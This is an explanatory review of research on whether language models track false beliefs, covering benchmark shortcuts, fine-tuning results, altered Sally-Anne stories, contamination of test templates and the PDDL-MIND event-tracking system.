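A model might not use a rule just because the rule works on a benchmark, so Zhong and colleagues also tested what models learn from these datasets. They used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

They compared two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees a question with its correct answer and learns to produce that answer directly. In reinforcement training, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and it receives a reward if the answer is right and in the required format.

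Training on ExploreToM, which had failed the audit, raised the larger model's score there from 62% to about 95% with either method. Its score on HI-TOM fell from 44% to about 35%. HI-TOM also has a shortcut, so this drop does not cleanly measure belief tracking, but it shows that the gain did not transfer to that test. AI judges also rated the logical consistency of the model's written reasoning lower, at 4.5 out of 10 before any training and 1.0 after reinforcement training.

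The results were better on the datasets that passed. *OpenToM* has stories in which one character moves an object, and *ToMATO* has conversations followed by questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge. The table gives the larger model's accuracy in percent. GPT-5 made the altered versions by changing a detail, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer also changed.

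| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| OpenToM, altered | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |
| ToMATO | 67.5 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| ToMATO, altered | 68.0 | 73.8 | 85.3 |

The altered stories show a clearer difference between reinforcement and supervised training than the originals do. If a model gets a share a of the original stories right and a share c of the altered ones, it must get both versions right in at least a + c − 1 of the pairs. Dividing by a gives the minimum share of its original successes that it also got right after the change. For *OpenToM*, this minimum is 79% after reinforcement training and 59% after supervised training. The supervised model was probably relying more on wording that stayed the same when the answer changed.

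Reinforcement training also helped with deeper nesting. When Zhong and colleagues used it to train the model on only *OpenToM*'s first-order questions, the model got 74% of second-order questions right, compared with 65% after supervised training and 46% with no training. When they trained the model on all of *OpenToM* and tested it on *ToMATO*, reinforcement training raised the score from 67.5% to 70.4%, while supervised training lowered it to 56.8%.

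Reinforcement can't be credited with all of this improvement, because the supervised model had to answer without reasoning, and Zhong and colleagues did not train one on worked examples of reasoning. When they used reinforcement without written reasoning, the model scored 78.7% on *OpenToM*, below the supervised model, so the improvement seems to require both the rewards and the reasoning.

### When is it legitimate to use a keyword?

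Zhong and colleagues think reinforcement with reasoning works because the model learns to focus on "anchor cues", the words and events that determine the answer. In one *OpenToM* story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them close by, and Grant moves one away from him. The question is how Matthew feels about this. While writing its reasoning, the trained model gave most weight to the sentences about Matthew's preference and the move.

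To test this more broadly, three PhD students marked the sentences that settle the answer in 100 stories. In 89% of cases, all the marked sentences were among the three to which the model gave most weight. The paper gives no equivalent figure for the other training methods, so it is unclear how much of this result came from reinforcement. Also, the weight a model gives to a sentence is only indirect evidence that the sentence affected its answer.

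Still, focusing on particular words is not a fault in itself. Nobody could answer story A without noticing that Sally left. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to separate good uses of a word from bad ones, by asking two questions about it:

- **Necessity:** if the word is present, how likely is the correct answer to change when something else replaces it?
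- **Sufficiency:** if the word is absent and the correct answer is a different one, how likely is adding the word to make this answer correct?

The name "Sally" is neither necessary nor sufficient, because calling her Emma changes nothing. A model whose answer depends on the name is making a mistake. The word "leaves" is necessary in story A, because the correct answer changes from the basket to the box if Sally stays. But it is not sufficient, because in story C Sally leaves and the correct answer is still the box. A model should use "leaves" together with the rest of the story, and it is taking a shortcut only if it ignores the rest.

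Researchers can test an irrelevant word by changing it and checking that the model's answer stays the same. If the word is necessary, they have to keep it and change its surroundings so that the correct answer changes, as between A and C.

The second kind of test is harder to interpret because the new surroundings add something else the model has to understand. A model might fail story C because it reacts only to "leaves", or because it doesn't infer that a friend's message changes what Sally believes. Joshi and colleagues show how large this problem can be with a different task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether models answer yes just because the sentences share many words. On pairs with high overlap where the right answer was no, the same model scored 56% on one test set and 94% on another. The lower-scoring set used constructions that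 were rare in the model's training data.

Some researchers think no single word in a dataset should predict the answer, a stricter standard that *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses. The five stories meet this standard for "leaves", since two of the four stories with that word have the answer "basket" and two have "box". They don't meet it for "tells" or "watches", which appear only in stories where the answer is "box". Adding a story in which a friend tells Sally about a missing ball, and she still thinks the marble is in the basket, could fix this for "tells".

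Research on animals has a similar problem. A chimpanzee that seems to know what a rival can see may only be reacting to the rival's posture, and even an animal that does understand what others can see has to rely on such observable signs. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, favour Marta Halina's solution, which is to vary the signs. An animal that treats closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head as equivalent is probably responding to what they have in common, which is that the other animal can't see. Stories B, C and E apply this solution to language models by having Sally learn about the move in a different way in each.

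### Position and word cues in a balanced test

In the same 2022 study, Trott and colleagues balanced a false-belief test against position cues. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as one in which Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. They varied four things: whether Sean knows about the move, which location the passage mentions first, which it mentions last, and how the final sentence begins. Each has two options, so every scenario has 2⁴ = 16 versions, making 192 passages in all. Every passage mentions each location twice. In one passage, Sean picks up a sweater from the basket at the start, which gives the basket an extra mention.

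Sean leaves the room in all of the sample passages, but in those where he knows about the move, he leaves after watching Anna move the book. All three rules from the table of five stories would therefore score 50% on passages built this way. A rule based on the word "watches" could do better.

Trott and colleagues had a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 complete a sentence about Sean, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the", and compared the probabilities it gave to the two locations. The correct location was more probable in 74.5% of passages. The probabilities depended on what Sean knew, but also on two cues that should have made no difference. The book's original location became relatively more probable when the passage mentioned it first, and when the final sentence used "thinks" rather than "goes to get". Which location was mentioned last had no significant effect.

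In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 41 models whose parameters are public. Fourteen were sensitive to what the character knew. The best score was again 74.5%, from versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. The average was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Scores rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

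People scored 82.7%, but this figure depends on which participants are included. Trott and colleagues kept 613 of the 1,156 online participants in the original study, and excluded the others mostly for failing a question about where the object was at the start or end. People scored 73.1% before that exclusion, counting only answers that named one of the two locations, which is slightly less than the best models. The higher figure is probably the better estimate for people who were paying attention, because many of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location.

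People, like the models, were more likely to name the original location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". One explanation is that saying someone "thinks" something can hint that it is false. The effect in people was close to the average across the 41 models, whereas what the character knew affected people much more than it affected any model. A bias towards a word is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing something people don't. Test designers should still use both phrasings equally often, because otherwise they may credit a model with tracking beliefs when it is reacting to a verb.

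These results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026, because the models in the main sample had at most 32 billion parameters and had to complete a sentence without reasoning first. Seven other models, most of them with around 70 billion parameters, did no better, scoring between 57.8% and 73.4%, but they also couldn't reason first. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the most capable models now often pass short Sally-Anne tests, though they still score below people on harder benchmarks.

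### Contamination and the learned template

A pass on a short Sally-Anne test is hard to interpret because the story is well known. Chen and colleagues, who built ToMBench, found that GPT-4 did better than people on false-belief tasks, though not on the benchmark as a whole. They suggest that models had seen many such stories in training, and that the stories follow a strict template in which one person moves something without another knowing, and the question is what the second person believes.

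Writing new stories, as Chen and colleagues did, stops a model from recalling an item word for word. But a model that has learned the template can still answer by recognising who left and where the object was before. The same rule works if the marble becomes a passport and the basket becomes a desk drawer.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured this sort of effect on other kinds of test in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, had at least one for every problem in a popular set of programming exercises. The filters that developers use to remove test items from training data each caught at most 6.5% of these duplicates.

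They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by just as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. It hardly changed on a related test of detective stories. The model seems to have learned how MuSR problems work rather than how to reason better in general, but the evidence that its general reasoning did not improve is weak, because its accuracy on the detective stories was close to chance both before and after training.

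The effect also varied between benchmarks. Reworded logic puzzles did not help with other puzzles from the same set, while reworded programming exercises also helped with a different programming test. None of these benchmarks tests false belief, but Sally-Anne stories resemble one another far more than most test items do, so their template should be at least as easy to learn.

In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) used a program called StorySim to generate stories that don't follow the Sally-Anne template. Characters move between rooms at random, apart from a few planned events, and the model has to say where one character thinks another is. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 both scored 100% on stories with the exact Sally-Anne set-up, but 75% and 87% on random stories with the same number of events. Knowing the template probably explains part of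 the gap, although random movements may also be harder to follow.

In longer StorySim stories, the models' most common error, apart from giving no answer, was to name the first place where the two characters had met. This position shortcut is similar to "answer the first location". GPT-4 made the error about equally often regardless of how long ago the character's belief had become out of date.

Newer reasoning models do very well on Sally-Anne stories, but possible contamination makes this result hard to interpret. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gave such models the original story and two variants, and warns that they may have done well because all three share a familiar structure. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses stories that avoid the standard templates and are designed so that a model can't get the right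 answer by repeating the most recent location or copying from the text.

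## What happens when a familiar story is changed?

A model that has learned the Sally-Anne template will predict that Sally looks where she left the marble. Researchers can check for this by changing a detail so that the template gives the wrong answer, for example by replacing the basket and box with glass jars. Since 2023 they have disagreed about how to interpret a model's failure to notice such a change. Most of their experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, which are far behind the best ones of 2026, so the scores are out of date, but the arguments about how to interpret them still apply.

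### Kosinski's 40 tasks

The dispute began with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), which reported rapid improvement on false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of the tasks, a version from January 2022 solved 70%, and davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90%. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text, since stories are full of characters who believe different things.

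A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the 40 tasks in August 2021. The models' training data ended before September 2021, so the models were very unlikely to have seen these stories. Half the tasks were transfer stories like Sally-Anne, and half were contents stories like the Smarties tube, in which a container holds something different from what its label suggests. But the character in every story had a false belief, so a model could pass by assuming that the character was always wrong.

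Kosinski later reworded the tasks and added three true-belief controls to each, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which a journal published in 2024. In one task, John puts a cat in a basket:

| Version | Where John will look |
|---|---|
| John leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box | basket |
| Mark moves the cat to the box before John leaves | box |
| John leaves, Mark moves the cat to the box, then phones John to tell him | box |
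| John leaves, and Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back | basket |

Each version also has a reversed form, with the basket and box swapped. Every story comes with two prompts, one about where the cat is and one about where John will look. A model gets credit for a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly.

Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% with the reworded tasks and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 75%. The gap between 20% and 75% may overstate the difference between the models. Like FANToM's "All" score, this scoring rule requires every prompt in a task to be answered correctly, which magnifies small differences in accuracy. If errors are independent, a model that gets 90% of prompts right will solve 19% of the tasks, and one that gets 98% right will solve 72%.

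Kosinski compared GPT-4's score of 75% with the performance of six-year-olds, but the children were tested in studies that scored more leniently. Many five-year-olds who pass a false-belief story fail its true-belief control, so the comparison probably understates how well GPT-4 did.

The controls rule out the shortcut of assuming that John is always wrong. A model could still pass all eight versions with another shortcut, the "saw or heard about the move" rule that got all five stories about Sally's marble right.

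### Ullman's alterations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested davinci-003 on two of Kosinski's original stories, each altered in four ways. The changes should be easy to handle for anyone who understands belief. In the first story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The second is about John's cat.

| Alteration | Davinci-003's answer | Probability |
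|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and Sam believes the friend | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the old place | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box, and John looks around the room | the old place | 97% |
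| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | the old place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the old place | 99% |

All eight answers were wrong, but some were unstable. When the transparent-bag prompt was "She loves eating", popcorn became the more likely answer, at 58%. Ullman first reported a wrong answer for this prompt too, then traced it to an accidental double space in the text.

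Some of the stories are also less clear than they seem. The transfer stories keep the original's statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, which fits awkwardly with the phone call in which Mark announces his plan. Kosinski's later version of this alteration removes that statement and has Mark phone after moving the cat. GPT-4 answered it correctly every time.

Ullman argued that a few such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a program answers 100 problems like 5 × 5 correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably not learned a general method for multiplying.

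Kosinski replied that eight examples from two tasks are weak evidence of how often a model fails, and that no set of failures can prove that an ability is absent. Failures can also have causes unrelated to the ability being tested. Kosinski's example is an intelligence test that disadvantaged poorer children because one question required knowing what a regatta is. Similarly, davinci-003 might have failed on the transparent bag because it didn't understand transparency.

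These are reasonable points, but they don't fully answer the multiplication argument. Evidence can make an ability unlikely without disproving it, and a consistent failure on one kind of story is more informative than scattered errors. It matters most whether the altered stories, like 213 × 261, require only the ability under test.

### A larger set of altered stories

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* addressed the complaint about sample size by applying up to four of Ullman's alterations to each of Kosinski's original stories. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the unaltered transfer stories. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the person who moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when "in" was changed to "on".

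Davinci-002, an older model from January 2022, did better on several of these, scoring 66.7% with transparent containers, 71.4% with "on" and 93.8% on questions about the mover. One possible explanation is that newer models had become more likely to name the old location. This would help on the original stories and hurt on the altered ones, where the object is always where the character thinks it is. It can't be the whole explanation, because newer models also improved on the stories in which someone tells the character. The percentages are rough because the set has only 73 transfer items.

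*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* also suggests that models trained to be helpful treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, so they may give too much weight to a label that the character can't read. A model could misread the questioner's intent in this way without being confused about what the character believes.

The paper's stricter conclusion is that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. A later experiment showed that, by this standard, many adults don't have it either.

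### Missing beliefs or missing inferences?

To answer correctly about a transparent container, a reader must infer that people can see into it, that Anna looked at it while reading the label, and that she recognised the contents. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested which of these inferences caused models' errors by stating them in the story one at a time.

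In one of Pi and colleagues' 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They ran every version 20 times on GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from March 2023.

| Wording | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| "transparent" only | 20% | 22% |
| "see-through" instead | 20% | 19% |
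| adds "that anyone can see inside of" | 20% | 19% |
| adds that Anna then looks at the container | 40% | 37% |
| adds that she looks and recognises what is inside | 90% | 54% |
| adds that she looks and recognises what the label says | 27% | not tested |
| adds that she looks and visualises what is inside | 56% | not tested |

Pi and colleagues added the last two versions as controls after seeing the main results. The label version has an equally long extra sentence, so GPT-4 didn't improve just because more text separated the word "jam" from the question. The visualising version also mentions Anna's mind and uses the phrase "what is inside". Together, these features may explain part of the improvement, but not the further rise from 56% to 90%.

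Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because the helpful versions are no more similar to Kosinski's originals than the unhelpful ones. They also conclude that its theory of mind was not robust, since knowing that people recognise what they look at is arguably part of theory of mind.

Keller and Eisenmann interpret the same results more favourably, attributing many of the errors to a poor model of the physical world, because a language model has never seen a transparent bag. The table doesn't support this very well. Spelling out that anyone could see inside made no difference to either model, whereas stating what Anna recognised made a large difference. GPT-4's main difficulty was inferring what Anna knew from what she looked at. This also counts against extending Kosinski's suggestion about transparency from davinci-003 to these later models.

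However, the most helpful sentence almost gives the answer away, because a model told that Anna recognised the ice cream hardly has to infer her belief. The 90% result shows that GPT-4 could use a stated fact about Anna's mind to work out what she likes, which is much easier than the original task.

### Adults fail some altered stories too

Ullman assumed that the alterations wouldn't trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, checked this with 757 adults. They wrote three stories, each with a standard version and four altered ones, and gave each participant a single item. In the standard version of one story, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in a cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge.

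People did well on the standard stories, on stories where Mia told Lucy about the move, and on questions about Mia. But when the containers were transparent, or when the juice was moved from *on* the cupboard to *on* the fridge, they tended to say that Lucy would look where she had left the juice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on both of these alterations, and also when Mia told Lucy about the move.

The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* points out that in both difficult alterations, Lucy can learn the truth only after she comes back into the kitchen. In the others, she knows it beforehand or the question is about someone else. The wording of the question may therefore explain the difficulty. "When Lucy comes back home, where will she look for the orange juice?" could mean where she will head as she walks in, before she has looked around, which would make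 the cupboard a sensible answer.

The stories in which Mia tells Lucy that she is *going to* move the juice are more revealing. Lucy believes her, but the story still includes the sentence about Lucy not knowing what happened while she was away. People resolved this apparent conflict and the GPT models did not. But GPT-4 had scored 83.3% on similar stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, so its failure here depended on the wording or how the question was asked.

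### How much should a failure count?

The usual argument is that if a model fails an altered story, it isn't tracking beliefs, and so it must have passed the original by matching a pattern.

The first step depends on how often someone who tracks beliefs would fail the same item. Suppose a model that knows only the template always fails. If adults fail 50% of the time, a failure is only twice as likely from that model as from an adult. If adults fail 5% of the time, it is 20 times as likely. GPT-4's score of 0% with transparent containers is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, and its failures when Mia tells Lucy are stronger evidence.

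People's failures don't excuse a model's, though, because the two may fail for different reasons. People may be answering a different question from the one the researcher intended, while the model may be reacting to a familiar template. Strachan and colleagues say they can't tell whether people and models failed because they stuck to the familiar script or because they overlooked a physical fact such as transparency. Asking for an explanation would help with people, but less with a model, because its written explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

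The second step is also too quick, because a model's ability can fall between tracking beliefs reliably and matching a template. A model might update a character's belief correctly after a phone call but not after a glance into a glass box. GPT-4's results look like either a partial ability of this kind or a collection of rules that covers only some ways of learning things. The experiments with altered stories don't distinguish between these two explanations.

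Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) responded to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They recommend following research on children and animals, which builds the case for an ability gradually from several kinds of evidence. Kosinski's controls exclude certain simple rules, and Pang and colleagues want researchers to test other explanations of his results too, such as associative learning. This approach seems more promising than looking for one decisive change to a story.

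### Stories selected because a model fails them

Ullman altered stories by hand, whereas Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, wrote a program called ExploreToM that searches for stories a particular model gets wrong. It builds each story from actions such as entering a room, moving an object, salting an apple or telling someone news. A character can also watch in secret, or miss something while distracted by a phone. As with ToMi, the program takes the correct answers from its record of every character's beliefs.

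The search adds three actions at a time. It asks the target model questions about the story so far and gives each partial story s a score:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. The second term, h(s), is a penalty of up to 0.1, in proportion to the share of random continuations that would fail to meet the researchers' requirements, such as having exactly three characters. The search extends partial stories with low scores first. If the model gets 40% of the questions right and 60% of continuations meet the requirements, the score is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44, so the search would extend this story before one on which the model gets 70% right.

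Sclar and colleagues ran the search with 18 combinations of actions. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 9% to 77% across them, with an average of 38%. The lowest accuracy for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, was 0%. The two models' lowest scores became the headline result, and The Decoder's *Language models still can't pass complex Theory of Mind tests, Meta shows* reported that GPT-4o "got the answers right only 9% of the time". GPT-4o got 61% right and Llama 57% on a random sample of questions from all the stories selected against each model. The sample included harder questions about what one character thinks another believes.

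Even 61% doesn't estimate how GPT-4o would do on ordinary stories, because the program kept the stories the model did badly on. Selecting stories this way lowers the score even when all the stories are equally hard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, and a researcher asks it ten questions about each of 50 stories. On its worst story, the model will get only about 65% right on average, just by chance. To estimate accuracy on ordinary stories, researchers would have to choose them without looking at the model's answers.

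Stories that ExploreToM selected to be hard for one model were also hard for others, so the low scores were not mainly due to chance. GPT-4o got 68% right on stories selected against Llama and 74% on those selected against Mixtral. A human checker agreed with the answer key on 99 of 100 questions, so errors in the key don't explain the low scores either. ExploreToM shows that GPT-4o fails on many clear stories, but it doesn't show how common such stories are.

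The failures also extended to questions that don't require tracking who believes what. GPT-4o scored 37% on questions to which every character would give the same answer, compared with 58% on questions where characters' answers would differ. Sclar and colleagues take this as evidence of poor state tracking.

Searching for stories that a model gets wrong doesn't remove shortcuts either, which is how ExploreToM could fail Zhong and colleagues' audit. A simple rule can still answer a story that GPT-4o gets wrong, because the program selects stories based on GPT-4o's mistakes and never checks them against such rules.

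### Published alterations and newer models

Ullman declined to provide a program for generating alterations, because developers could train a model on its output. The model would then pass that kind of test without anyone learning how general its ability was. Ullman apologised to future researchers for publishing the eight examples.

These later successes are weaker evidence for the same reason that some failures are. Suppose a model that tracks beliefs would pass a test with an altered story 95% of the time. If a template-matching model would pass only 5% of the time when the alteration is new, passing is strong evidence of belief tracking. Once the template-matching model has trained on the alteration and passes 90% of the time, passing is barely evidence of belief tracking.

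ExploreToM's training results show how uneven such gains can be. Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 80,000 of ExploreToM's questions and answers, and its score on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%. ToMi's stories are about people who come and go and move objects, and ExploreToM also generates stories of this kind. The model's score on FANToM's conversations stayed near zero, though Sclar and colleagues think this is because those conversations are much longer than the training stories.

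Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, have since done much better on Ullman's alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that such models failed completely on only two kinds of altered story, those with transparent containers and those where the object is *on* something. Adults failed the same two kinds in Strachan and colleagues' experiment.

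| Alteration to the transfer story | GPT-4, 2023 | Adults | Reasoning models, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | 0% | failed | some complete failures |
| "in" becomes "on" | 0% | failed | some complete failures |
| Someone tells the character | 83.3% | passed | no complete failures |
| Question about the mover | 68.8% | passed | no complete failures |

The GPT-4 figures come from *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, so the stories and the way the questions were asked differ somewhat between columns. The results still suggest that by 2026 reasoning models failed outright only where the answer key is disputable or the inference is also hard for people. The models probably hadn't just memorised Ullman's published answers, since they would then have passed the two items they failed.

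One of the mistakes does look like template matching. In a story where a flower is in plain view, a summary of Claude's reasoning called it "a classic false belief task" and concluded that a man named Adu would be wrong about where the flower was. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* rejects this interpretation, arguing that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Pi and colleagues' method could help test that explanation. If Claude still got the story wrong after a sentence was added saying that Adu looked at the flower and recognised it, difficulty picturing the scene would no longer be a good explanation.

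Two of the reasoning models in that study, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini, date from early 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may no longer make these mistakes. If they don't, a better test would have the character learn the truth in a way no published alteration uses, such as John hearing the cat miaow from inside the box.

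## Do harder benchmarks test belief reasoning or event tracking?

Since the most capable models now often pass short Sally-Anne stories, researchers have turned to longer ones with more people, objects and movements. Models still make mistakes on these, but it is harder to tell why. Suppose Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box and then to a drawer. If a model says that Sally will look in the box, it may have gone wrong in any of three ways:

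- **It misread the events.** For example, it took the story to mean that Sally left after the first move.
- **It lost track of the state of the world.** It understood each sentence, but by the end it no longer had a correct record of where the marble had been or who had been in the room.
- **It drew the wrong conclusion about the belief.** It knew that Sally had missed both moves and still answered "box".

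*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* tries to separate these causes with PDDL-MIND, a system that performs some of the steps for the language model. If a model does much better with help on one step, that step was probably the problem. The paper concludes that current benchmarks mainly test whether a model can read events and track state. However, PDDL-MIND also does some of the belief tracking, which weakens this conclusion.

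### Two benchmarks set in apartments

The paper uses two benchmarks set in simulated apartments and FANToM, the set of conversations that people join and leave. The first apartment benchmark, *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), has 134 videos of a person searching for everyday objects, with text describing the apartment and the person's actions. Half of its 600 two-option questions are about what the person believes, and half are about what they are looking for.

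In a typical belief question, Elizabeth is about to open the fridge. If she wants a bottle of wine, does she think there is one inside? The better answer is yes, even if the fridge contains no wine, because she would otherwise have little reason to open it. GPT-4 got 97% of such questions right when the object was there and 12% when it was not. Jin and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 tracked the state of the world but did not distinguish it from the person's belief. Always answering according to where the object actually is would produce almost the same scores, 100% and 0%.

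*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) added a second person. It has 225 interactions and 900 questions with three options each. The questions are about what one person believes, whether they are trying to help or hinder the other, and what they think the other wants. In one interaction, John asks Mary where the beer is, she sends him to the coffee table, and he finds it there. The test-taker must then say where Mary is *least* likely to have believed the beer was if she was trying to hinder him. The answer is the coffee table, because she would not have sent him to the right place on purpose. People got 93.5% of the questions right, and GPT-4o got 50.6%.

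### One story, step by step

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a formal language for describing actions to planning software. PDDL-MIND uses it to define the conditions and effects of a few actions, such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling. For example, Karen can open the microwave only if she is in the kitchen, and once she opens it, she has seen everything inside.

In one MMToM-QA story, the fridge holds two dish bowls and a bottle of wine, and the microwave holds a salmon, a condiment bottle and a bag of chips. Karen opens and closes the fridge, then opens and closes the microwave. Has she been trying to get a bag of chips or a remote control? PDDL-MIND handles the question in four steps:

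1. GPT-4o translates the description of the apartment into formal statements, such as that the chips are in the microwave.
2. GPT-4o translates Karen's behaviour into five actions: move to the fridge, open it, close it, open the microwave, close it.
3. A program checks each action against the rules and carries it out. It drops the first one, presumably because the rules treat a fridge as an object and not as a place to go. After each of the others, it updates a list of what Karen has seen, which ends up including the chips but no remote control.
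4. GPT-4o reads this record and answers the question.

The correct answer is the remote control, since Karen saw the chips and left them there. GPT-4o noticed this and wrote that she might be looking for something else, but it still chose the chips because nothing she did suggested a remote control. The record of events was correct, so this was a reasoning error.

In a story about a man named David, the error came earlier, when GPT-4o listed a kitchen cabinet as a location, as if it were a room. The program therefore rejected David's attempt to open it, and GPT-4o had to work out what he wanted from a record in which he had not seen any cabinets.

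### What the extra steps add

The table shows accuracy in percent. In the "alone" rows, the model reads the original text and reasons in writing before it answers.

| | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o with PDDL-MIND, but writing its own rules | 74.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o with PDDL-MIND, but without the program's record | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
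| GPT-4o with full PDDL-MIND | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 or 78.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 69.4 | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with full PDDL-MIND | 90.9 | 88.6 | 79.3 |

The paper gives two FANToM scores for GPT-4o with the full system, 78.5 and 80.0. The table that lists 78.5 for GPT-4o lists 80.0 for Kimi-K2, so the 80.0 given for GPT-4o may be a copying error.

On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o with PDDL-MIND scored higher than people who had only the text. Those people scored 82.5%, and people who also saw the video scored 93.0%. On FANToM, PDDL-MIND compares less well with people than the paper suggests. The paper compares PDDL-MIND's average over single questions with a human score of 87.5, which is the stricter "All" score of the students who took the test. On single questions the students averaged about 92%, so PDDL-MIND was at least 11 points behind them.

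Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from the translated events alone, without the program. They account for 16 of the 27 points gained on MMToM-QA and 38 of the 47 gained on MuMA-ToM. GPT-4o did the translating itself, so it could read the events well enough when that was its only task, although the gains might suggest that it had been misreading the stories.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues also counts against misreading as the main cause. When they gave GPT-4o the true list of actions, its score on MuMA-ToM rose only from 50.6% to 53.2%. The two studies used different prompts and formats, so their results are not directly comparable, but some of the 38 points probably came from how PDDL-MIND presents the events rather than from getting them right.

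Of the three PDDL-MIND versions, GPT-4o did worst with the one that required it to write its own rules. The paper treats writing rules as a separate difficulty, since a model can be bad at formally describing a world and still reason well about someone in it.

On MMToM-QA, the gains from PDDL-MIND also varied by question type and came mostly on goal questions, which ask what a person wants. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on goal questions and from 85.3% to 91.0% on belief questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 89.0% on goal questions but fell from 93.3% to 92.7% on belief questions.

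It may have done so partly by creating a shortcut. PDDL-MIND gives the model a list of what the person has seen, and in at least two of the four kinds of goal question, as in the one about Karen, the correct answer is the object the person has not yet seen. A model could pick whichever object is missing from the list without considering why someone would leave the chips in the microwave.

### The 40 inspected failures

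The developers inspected 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong with the full system, 20 from each apartment benchmark. The record was wrong or incomplete in 13 cases, and in the other 27 GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from a correct record. Since the full system gets about 12% of questions wrong, they estimate that GPT-4o would still get about 8% wrong with a perfect record.

The sample is small, and 27 out of 40 is compatible with a true share of about 52% to 80%. A bigger problem is that the sample includes only errors GPT-4o still made with all of PDDL-MIND's help. If the record also makes the reasoning easier, as the list of seen objects seems to, then some of the errors it removed were reasoning errors too. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to how often GPT-4o reasons badly about minds without that help.

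### The program also tracks what each person knows

The program keeps a separate list for each person of what they have seen and heard. In one FANToM conversation, Linda mentions her golden retriever while Kailey is getting coffee. The program would add this remark to the "heard" list of everyone present, which leaves out Kailey. To answer "Who knows this?", the model only has to find the people whose lists include the remark. GPT-4o's accuracy on these information-access questions rose from 27.1% to 72.9%.

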